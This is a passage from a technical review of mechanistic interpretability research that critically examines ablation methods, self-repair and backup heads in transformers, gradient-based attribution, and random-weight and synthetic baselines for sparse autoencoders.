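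In Li and Webb's ordinary 12-layer transformer, trained on this task, three attention heads in an early layer compared the third token with the first two. Their outputs were similar for any two examples that followed the same rule, even when the tokens differed. An earlier team that included Webb had found such heads in pretrained language models, where later heads apply the rule to the new tokens. The 12-layer transformer lacked those later heads and instead appeared to rotate the stored tokens so that the right one reached the output.

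To compare architectures, they measured a flip rate. They averaged the third-token activations over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference to a new ABA prompt's third-token activations in every layer should make the model act as if the rule were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires.

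The flip rate was 100% for the ordinary transformer, for a version with separate MLP weights for each position, and for one that used a single matrix for queries, keys and values. Replacing the dot product in attention with a small MLP gave about 90%, with more variation between runs. An MLP with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

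The training data made much more difference. In one experiment, some tokens appeared only in role A during training and others only in role B. As the share of such tokens rose from 0 to 100%, the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero, even though the models still answered nearly all ordinary test prompts correctly. They had learned which tokens to expect in each role rather than learning the rule, so the flip rate measures something that accuracy doesn't.

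A high flip rate is causal evidence that a model represents the rule separately from the tokens, but it doesn't show how the model works out the rule or applies it. The plain MLP has no attention heads, so at least that part of the circuit must differ from the transformer's. Li and Webb say it is still unknown how the MLP does the task. Their intervention was also broader in the MLP, which has no separate stream for each position, so they had to add the difference to its whole hidden vector.

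### Why one layer is not enough

Some changes do remove a mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied two-layer transformers that predict sequences in which each item is one of ten states. Each training sequence comes from one of $K$ fixed tables, which give the probability of each next state given the current one. The input doesn't identify which table the sequence comes from.

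The model can predict the next state in four ways. Suppose the sequence so far is A B A C A B A. The simplest method is to count states, which gives A a probability of 4/7. A better one is to count what has followed A, which gives B a probability of 2/3. The other two use the same counts to identify which of the $K$ training tables produced the sequence, then predict from the memorised table.

All four appeared in the same architecture, depending on $K$ and the length of training. Every model began by counting states. Models trained on few tables then memorised them. Models trained on many tables switched abruptly to using an induction head to count what follows the current state, and could then predict sequences from tables they had never seen. For intermediate numbers of tables, some models generalised for a while and later switched to memorising.

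Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time. The better memorising method uses the attention and MLP in both layers. The first attention layer looks up the previous state and the first MLP encodes the result. The second attention layer pools this information over the whole sequence to identify the table, and the second MLP uses it to make the prediction. A one-layer transformer has only one attention step and one MLP, so it can't carry out all of these steps, which explains why all four methods need at least two layers.

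The induction head doesn't need the MLPs. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer without them and used it to predict how sequence length affects the time an induction head takes to form. The prediction held in the standard transformer, which suggests that the same algorithm forms in both. However, the wiring differs, because the head's inputs in the standard model ran mainly through the first MLP. They also showed that the memorising circuit can in some cases be set up to generalise as well as an induction head does, so we can't tell from a network's predictions which of the two it uses, even if those predictions are the best possible.

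### Shared keys and values in larger models

Architecture seems to matter more in Venkatesh's *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which compares two families of pretrained language models. Each attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while groups of heads share them in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. For recalling facts, this meant removing 50 heads from Pythia-1.4B and one from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For repeated sequences, it meant removing 22 from the Pythia model and 6 from the Qwen model.

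The two families also differ in their training data, tokenisers and training recipes, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so this isn't a matched comparison. In two of the three Qwen models, the most important heads for recalling facts and for a task about people's names were both in the first attention layer. Removing a head there may damage something that many tasks need. Venkatesh's control doesn't test this, because it removed randomly chosen heads from the middle layers. The results show that the two families respond very differently to losing heads, but are weak evidence that sharing keys and values changes the circuit for a particular task.

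### When two mechanisms count as the same

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition doesn't require researchers to describe either mechanism.

No one can check every network, so they use an approximation. They take a model and alter parts outside its circuit for the task to make a variant that should still work the same way. They then test whether the variant's activations are closer to the original model's or to a second model's. Two sets of activations are "close" if a linear map can turn one into the other and back. They repeat this many times, starting from each model in turn. If the variants are always closer to their own originals, the score is 0. If they are equally likely to be closer to either model,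 the score is about 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. They then tested models on a task that involves completing a sentence with the right person's name. Earlier work had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

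The method can be used without interpreting the circuit, but we have to identify which parts belong to it, and a mistake there would produce variants that work differently from the original. We also can't use the method to determine whether two networks share individual directions. A linear map can undo any rotation, so two seeds whose residual streams were rotated copies of each other would count as the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the disc and the torus as one family, but the two would not match perfectly, since a linear map can take one to the other but not back.

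### What recurs in modular addition

Researchers mostly compare networks that have already learned the task, so matching behaviour is little evidence of matching circuits. In modular addition, the algorithm recurs if we describe it as placing numbers on circles and combining the results from several frequencies. It is less clear whether it recurs if we also specify how the network combines the two numbers, which is the point in dispute about the Clock algorithm.

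Only the family of possible subspaces recurs across networks. Every network that uses circles modulo 113 draws them from the same 56, but which circles it uses depends on the seed. Changing how the inputs enter an MLP can also double the number of dimensions used for each circle. There is no reason to expect the individual directions inside a plane to recur, since rotating the axes leaves every logit unchanged.

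Adding 1 to a number always turns its point on a given circle by the same angle. This symmetry lets researchers list the 56 circles in advance. Nobody knows of a symmetry that would provide a similar list for ordinary text, so if two language models share a subspace, researchers can't tell whether the task requires it or whether it results from the models' similar designs and training data.

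## Do ablations show what a part of a layer does?

Many of the findings so far depend on ablation. If removing a part of a network damages a behaviour, researchers conclude that the network uses that part, which is the third sense of "true". If removing the part changes nothing, it is less safe to conclude that the network doesn't use it, because other parts can make up for the loss. The result also depends on what researchers replace the removed part with.

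### What to put in place of a missing part

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its use on attention heads to a 2019 study that tested each of the 144 heads in the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used to find their circuits, replaces the output with its average over many inputs. Resample ablation, which causal scrubbing also uses, replaces it with the part's output on another input.

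Each method can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 when a statement is true and 6 when it is false, and a later layer subtracts this output from 5 and adds the result to the score for "true". The layer normally adds 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Zero ablation sets the neuron's output to 0, so the layer adds 5 whether the statement is true or false, which is five times what it normally adds for a true one.

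Mean ablation sets the neuron to 5, which adds nothing to the score. But the neuron never outputs 5 on a real statement, so other parts that read it may respond unpredictably. Resampling always gives a real value, 4 or 6. A replacement from a statement with the same truth value changes nothing, while one from a statement with the opposite truth value flips the evidence. The rest of the network is still processing the original statement, so it may receive a combination of signals that no single input would produce. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

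### Two heads that cover for each other

Suppose that head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A later head, B, adds whatever is still missing from 3.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model's answer changes when two heads are removed together but not when either is removed alone, a researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. Kadem and Zheng point out that the importance of a head in such a case depends on which other heads are present.

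Even the full table doesn't show how one head makes up for the loss of the other. In another network, both heads might always add 3, and a later MLP might cap the total at 3. The four scores would be the same, even though B would never respond to the loss of A. To distinguish the two networks, a researcher can remove A while holding B at its normal output. The score then falls to 0 in the first network, where B is held at 0, and stays at 3 in the second, where B is held at 3.

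### Removing and swapping whole layers

Researchers first saw this robustness in image networks with residual connections, which still worked after losing a layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the experiment on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely changed the model's predictions.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. The first layer was again an exception. Without it, the models spread their predictions over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer works more like an extension of the token embedding.

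Swapping two layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. A layer can work one place early only if the directions it reads already carry roughly the same information there. The result suggests that neighbouring layers use the residual stream in compatible ways, though it doesn't show which directions they use.

Deleting a layer damaged GPT-2 less than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect two causes. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Its layers are also smaller, so deleting one removes less. If they are right, the damage from an ablation depends partly on how a model was trained and how its designers divided it into layers.

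### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues studied what the remaining layers do after an ablation. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output raises the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

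For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation might also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

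In self-repair, a later part supplies what the ablation removed, as head B does, while in erasure, a later part cancels what an earlier part wrote. For example, if an early part adds 3 and a later part subtracts whatever the early part added, the total is 0 with or without the early part. So an ablation may have no effect either because a later part made up for the missing output or because a later part would have cancelled that output anyway.

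An earlier team had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout caused them. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout but still showed self-repair, so self-repair must have at least one other cause. It is odd that a network would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break part of the network, which would favour networks that can work without it.

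### Finding the backup heads

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small belong to the circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

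To find such heads, they measure the effect of removing each head from the intact network, and again after removing the three main heads. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grew. In the two-head example, B's effect grows from 0 to 3 once A is gone, while an irrelevant head's effect stays at 0. Removing only B or only the irrelevant head from the intact network has no effect, so this test can't distinguish them.

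The ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665, but this comparison favors the new method, which is given the three main heads in advance. Methods that also removed those three heads, but measured importance only afterwards, scored at most 0.767.

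Gong and colleagues then checked whether any similar damage would have exposed the same heads. They removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to be at similar depths and to do about as much harm when removed, and the score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Removing heads also changes how strongly layer normalisation rescales the stream, but holding the rescaling fixed raised the score to 0.983, so the change in rescaling can't explain the result.

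They also used the test that separates the two networks in the earlier example. After removing the three main heads, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. So these heads' response to the removal does preserve the behaviour. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

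### Repair or ordinary opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later parts counteract the earlier one all the time, so removing the earlier part only leaves them less to counteract and doesn't require any dormant part to become active.

They tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. Each statement had a partner with the opposite truth value and otherwise the same wording. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values, which they describe as doses. At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. If $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the normal one, setting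 the neuron to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

For the neuron that outputs 4 on true statements and 6 on false ones, zero ablation gives a dose of 5 on a true statement and −5 on a false one. Setting the neuron's output to 0 therefore exaggerates its signal on true statements and reverses it on false ones. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for this neuron, but it can miss the midpoint when $m$ differs between pairs.

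For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which they call counterweights. Suppose a counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. It contributes −1 in the intact network, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. A researcher who compared only the intact network with one ablation would see the unit's contribution to the answer change from negative to positive, and might conclude that the unit had begun to compensate for the ablation.

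Intermediate doses can distinguish the two explanations. Head B in the earlier example adds 3 minus whatever A adds, so if we halve A's output to 1.5, B adds 1.5. A head that switches on only when A's output falls below some threshold would add nothing until then. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to three doses, and the lines predicted the units' contributions at two further doses fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). They acknowledge that other smooth curves might also fit. They also chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words connected with truth, so the share of counterweights among them may not be typical.

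The results from GPT-2 Small partly support them. Seven of the ten testable heads in the name circuit followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The backup heads, which Gong and colleagues call dormant, already contributed 0.57 logits before any removal, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed. This fits a constant opposition, although several heads that switch on at different thresholds could produce a similar average.

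Layers often oppose each other in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was missing early in training and grew stronger later. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't be the general explanation for its backup heads.

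The dispute is about what the later parts are doing. Under either explanation, the effect of a single ablation is a poor measure of what the removed part contributes in the intact network.

### Training with a loss at every layer

In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) tried to train a network that compensates less. The model had six layers with six attention heads each and learned from grade-school instructional text. It differed from an ordinary transformer in three ways.

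One change splits the residual stream into two parts, $x = x_t + x_e$. The token stream $x_t$ holds the original token vector and never changes, while $x_e$ starts at zero and collects everything the layers add. Kerce argues that freezing $x_t$ removes a channel in which the network could hide redundant computation. But in the paper's equations the layers read only the sum, and

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x_t + x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)},$$

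which is the ordinary residual stream. A layer can still cancel the token vector by writing its negative into $x_e$. The split makes the bookkeeping clearer, but it doesn't restrict what the network can compute.

Kerce also gave each attention head a gate, which multiplies the head's output by learned values between 0 and 1 that depend on the query. The gate can turn the head off at positions where its output isn't useful.

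The main change is to the training signal. An ordinary transformer predicts the next token only after its last layer. Kerce's model makes a prediction after every layer, using the same output matrix each time, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_5 + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell + 1}{6}\, \mathcal{L}_\ell,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\ell$ is the prediction loss after layer $\ell$. The five extra losses have a combined weight of 0.25, compared with 1 for the final one. Kerce's idea is that a layer that has to help with the prediction itself can't leave the work to later layers.

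The control model had the same split stream, gates, data and training settings, but was trained on only the final loss. The extra losses changed how the model works. With them, 26% of predictions had settled by the end of the second layer, compared with 5% in the control.

Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. In the capitalisation task, the model must copy the capital letters of a name, and in the gender task, it must choose the right pronoun. The Winograd task requires general knowledge to tell what a pronoun in a sentence refers to.

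| Task | Cases | Change with extra losses (percentage points) | Change in control (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

Kerce also rescaled the capitalisation heads instead of removing them. As their strength varied from 0 to 1.5 times normal, capitalisation changed smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. Kerce interprets these results as "unmasked modularity", meaning that ordinary training hides specialised parts behind redundancy and the extra losses expose them.

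These ratios are less reliable than they look. The capitalisation result comes from eight cases, and a chart in the same paper gives the effect as −2.7 points instead of −11.4, and −0.7 for the control. The ratio of 23 comes from a task in which removing the heads slightly improved the answers. The 95% confidence intervals for both averages in that ratio include zero (−0.38 to 3.12 with the extra losses, −0.12 to 0.23 in the control). If the control's true average were 0.2, the ratio would be below 6.

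The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence. The standard deviation across individual cases was 6.32 points with the extra losses and 0.63 in the control. However, a model's confidence also affects how far its probabilities move. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and an ablation reduces the right answer's lead by 1 logit. A 99% probability for the right answer would fall to about 97%, but a 70% probability would fall to about 46%. Kerce doesn't report the two models' final losses, so a difference in confidence could account for part of the gap.

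The comparison also assumes that the same two heads do the same job in both models. Head numbers are arbitrary, and two separately trained models may use different heads for the same job. In the control, removing the pair that Kerce associates with capitalisation reduced the right answer's probability on the gender task by 3.3 points, more than removing either pair did in the other model. Kerce treats this as a sign of entangled computation. It might also mean that the control uses these heads mainly for gender, in which case the small effect of removing them on capitalisation is weak evidence about redundancy.

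The control's small effects also cannot be the kind of self-repair McGrath and colleagues saw, in which a later attention layer compensates for the ablation. The heads are in the last layer, so only that layer's MLP and the final normalisation come after them. The effects may instead be small because earlier layers had already supplied most of the answer.

Even if larger tests confirm the difference, the extra losses may have removed the redundancy instead of revealing specialised heads hidden behind it. The two models have different weights and their predictions settle at different depths, so specialised heads in one are not evidence of hidden specialised heads in the other. Kerce's conclusion that researchers can engineer modularity fits this reading better than the word "unmasked" does. A better test would remove groups of heads from the control, as Gong and colleagues did with GPT-2,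 and check whether removing each group affects only one task. The evidence so far, from one pair of small models, suggests that the training signal can change how much a network depends on particular heads.

### Directions that act through unused pathways

Ablations can hide a part's role, but an intervention can also suggest a role that a direction doesn't normally have. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing an activation along one direction can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this.

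For example, suppose there are two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. The coordinate $p$ is 1 for French and −1 for code, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use $q$ by adding $2q$ to the score for French, but $q$ is 0 on every normal input. The rest of the network contributes 1 to the score on French inputs and −1 on code.

Now take the direction halfway between the two axes, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and use activation patching to copy its value from a code input into a French one. The French activation is $(1, 0)$ and the code activation is $(-1, 0)$, so their components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is

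$$(1, 0) - \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 0) - (1, 1) = (0, -1).$$

The score for French changes from 1 to −1, which makes $v$ appear to carry the language. But $q$ is now −1, a value it had on neither input. Copying $p$ alone would have had no effect, because nothing uses $p$, and neither would copying $q$ alone, because $q$ is 0 on both inputs.

Real cases may be less clear. If $q$ were 0.2 on French inputs and −0.2 on code, it would carry a little of the signal, and $v$ would be a partly accurate description of how the network represents language. The patch would change $q$ from 0.2 to −1, which is three times as large as the real difference between the inputs, so the experiment would exaggerate the direction's real causal role. Researchers can check for this by patching the two coordinates separately and comparing the patched values with those on normal inputs.

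### Estimating effects from gradients

A large network has too many parts to ablate one by one on many inputs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. In attribution patching, they multiply the gradient of the loss with respect to a part's output by the change the ablation would make to that output. One backward pass then gives estimates for every part.

McCann compared such estimates with measured effects in five versions of the bracket-tracking transformer. The correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three versions, parts with higher estimates tended to have smaller measured effects. For the six layers of a Pythia-70m model, the correlation was 0.05. These correlations are imprecise because each comes from ten or fewer parts, but useful estimates would have produced much higher ones.

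McCann blames the small gradients of a fully trained network. Suppose the loss is $(a - 2)^2$, where $a$ is a part's output, and training has brought $a$ to 2.1. The gradient there is 0.2, so the estimated change in loss from an ablation that sets $a$ to 0 is $0.2 \times (-2.1) = -0.42$, a small improvement. The loss actually rises by 3.99, from 0.01 to 4.

Integrated gradients avoid this error by averaging the gradient along the whole path from one value to the other. In the example, the average is −1.9, and $-1.9 \times (-2.1) = 3.99$, exactly the measured change. McCann got correlations above 0.9995 on the bracket models and 0.98 on Pythia with this method. The method guarantees this match, because adding up a function's slope along a path always gives its total change. As McCann acknowledges, the match shows only that the calculation works and doesn't confirm any explanation of the network.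 The method also saves no computation, since McCann used 32 gradient calculations for each part, whereas an ablation needs only one run of the altered network.

Gradient estimates sometimes work. When Gong and colleagues replaced their ablations with a refined form of attribution patching, applied before and after removing the main heads, they still found the backup heads with a score of 0.938. They took gradients of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Training does not minimize this lead, so its gradients probably stay large enough to be useful.

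## Tests that separate real structure from artefact

Interpretability methods nearly always return a result. An SAE produces a dictionary from whatever activations it receives, and a search for important heads produces a ranking even if the differences between heads are noise. To test whether a result reflects what a network has learned, researchers can run the same method on a network that has learned nothing, or on one whose workings they already know. They can also use the result to predict an experiment's outcome before running it.

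### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because a standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers get an explanation from a system that lacks the mechanism they are looking for.

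One of its examples is a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. The usual correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, but it wouldn't rule out cases where a random network really does carry the information. For example, "wonderful" and "awful" are different tokens, so they produce different activations in almost any network, and a trained classifier can learn to tell them apart.

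A better comparison is between the trained network's score and the scores of several random versions. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 random versions, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model. One version was the trained model, and another had the model's initial weights. In a third, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In a fourth, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings and output matrix.

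The fifth version kept all the trained weights but received a new random vector as input each time a token occurred. Heap and colleagues expected its interpretability scores to be at chance level, because no latent could respond consistently to any word.

To score a latent, a language model first wrote an explanation of it from examples of where it fires. The language model then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation, whether those tokens activate the latent. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while scores for the version with noise input were near chance.

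The gap in score between trained and random versions was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' comparison of their one-layer transformer with a randomised copy. So the score may be more informative for small transformers. However, Heap and colleagues made each dictionary 64 times as wide as the model's residual stream, so the dictionaries grew from 32,768 latents in the smallest model to 262,144 in the largest. Either the larger model or the larger dictionary could have narrowed the gap.

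### What the scores missed

Heap and colleagues could separate the trained models from the random ones by measuring how many different tokens each latent responds to. For a latent's strongest examples, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

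Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed lower in the random models. One latent from the model with its initial weights fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training devices and Asics shoes. A latent like this gets a high score because it is easy to explain, even though it only detects a token.

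High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. The version with noise input had the highest-entropy latents because they fired on an arbitrary mixture of tokens. The trained model differed in that some of its latents fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. Researchers need to look at entropy and interpretability together for each latent, because averages hide this difference.

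The random networks do contain sparse structure, which may be why SAEs work on them. Suppose the token vectors are sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries. A random matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse strengths along new directions. An SAE trained on $Wx$ could recover them correctly, but they would come from the text rather than from anything the layer had learned. Heap and colleagues also found that a random MLP can make activations look sparser than its inputs. A tie between trained and random networks therefore shows that the score can't detect learning. It doesn't show that the latents are false.

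*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other null models for narrower questions. Randomising one block tests whether a result depends on what that block has learned. A partly trained model helps show when the structure appeared. Randomly rotating the activations tests whether a result depends on particular axes. Nalagatla's evidence for raw channels lacks this last comparison.

### Dictionaries with random parts

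Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In the first version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. In the second, they fixed the encoder at random values and trained the directions and each latent's firing threshold. In the third, which they call the soft-frozen decoder, they trained the directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

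They compared these with ordinary SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. In the interpretability test, a language model predicts which passages activate a latent, given the latent's description. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures its accuracy as a classifier. The causal editing test copies some latent values from one token to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

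In the summary of results, SAEs with random parts scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the scores for SAEs with random parts come from different random versions. The table gives the underlying results for one SAE design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds.

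| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random version matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Three seeds each are too few to conclude that the trained and random SAEs are equal in the remaining comparisons.

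The editing test could hardly have shown a difference in two of the three layers. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In those two layers, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

The version that did best is also less random than it sounds. A direction with similarity 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as

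$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $r$ and training can choose it freely. If $u$ points along a true feature, the latent's similarity to that feature is about 0.6. The best match among 73,728 random directions in this layer would be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the latents have almost no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but the constraint leaves plenty of room for a partial match. The encoder is also free to learn, and the interpretability test looks only at when a latent fires.

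Two further results support their argument better. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the free part to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. When they fixed the encoder at random values, so that training could adjust only the point at which each latent activates, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. In a dictionary of this size, some random directions will match a recognisable topic by chance. Researchers who report only their best latents can't tell whether those are chance matches.

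Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend reporting the gap on each measure rather than a single pass or fail.

### Synthetic features

Even an SAE that beats every random baseline may have missed most of the features. Researchers can check this only if they know what the features are, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE settings that matched the data: 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

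When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent.

They then made some features much rarer than others, which is more realistic. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Under this distribution, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, and the rarest fires about once in 300,000 samples. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data without learning most of the features.

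The equal-frequency test was close to the limit of what can be recovered. By the compressed sensing rule described earlier, recovering sparse strengths takes about $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions, which is about 101 for $n = 3{,}200$ and $k = 20$. The data have 100. The rule is only approximate, but it helps explain why these data were so difficult. Heap and colleagues used easier data, with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about 5 active at a time. Their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was well chosen.

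The ranking of the designs also depends on the data. TopK did best here and on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but it did badly in Nelson and colleagues' synthetic test, where features could have negative strengths. On Gemma's real activations, TopK SAEs with random parts again came close to fully trained ones, so Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over. A synthetic test can show that a method fails even when its assumptions hold, but it can't show whether a real layer meets those assumptions.

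Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a compromise between synthetic data and real text. They used a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right person's name. Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name and their order. They used these attributes to build a dictionary, checked that it could reconstruct and edit the activations well, and then compared SAEs with it.

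The SAEs found interpretable latents but were worse at changing the model's answer, even when trained only on sentences of this type. When one of two attributes in the activations had a slightly larger magnitude, the SAEs tended to learn only that one, even if the network used both. They also tended to split a two-valued attribute, such as the order of the names, into many latents with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both problems in toy models. However, their comparison favours the attributes that people chose, and a dictionary that divides the task differently could still be useful.

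### Networks with built-in circuits

To test claims about circuits, researchers need networks whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs directly into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers can compute. A researcher can run a circuit-finding method on the resulting network and compare the circuit it finds with the program.

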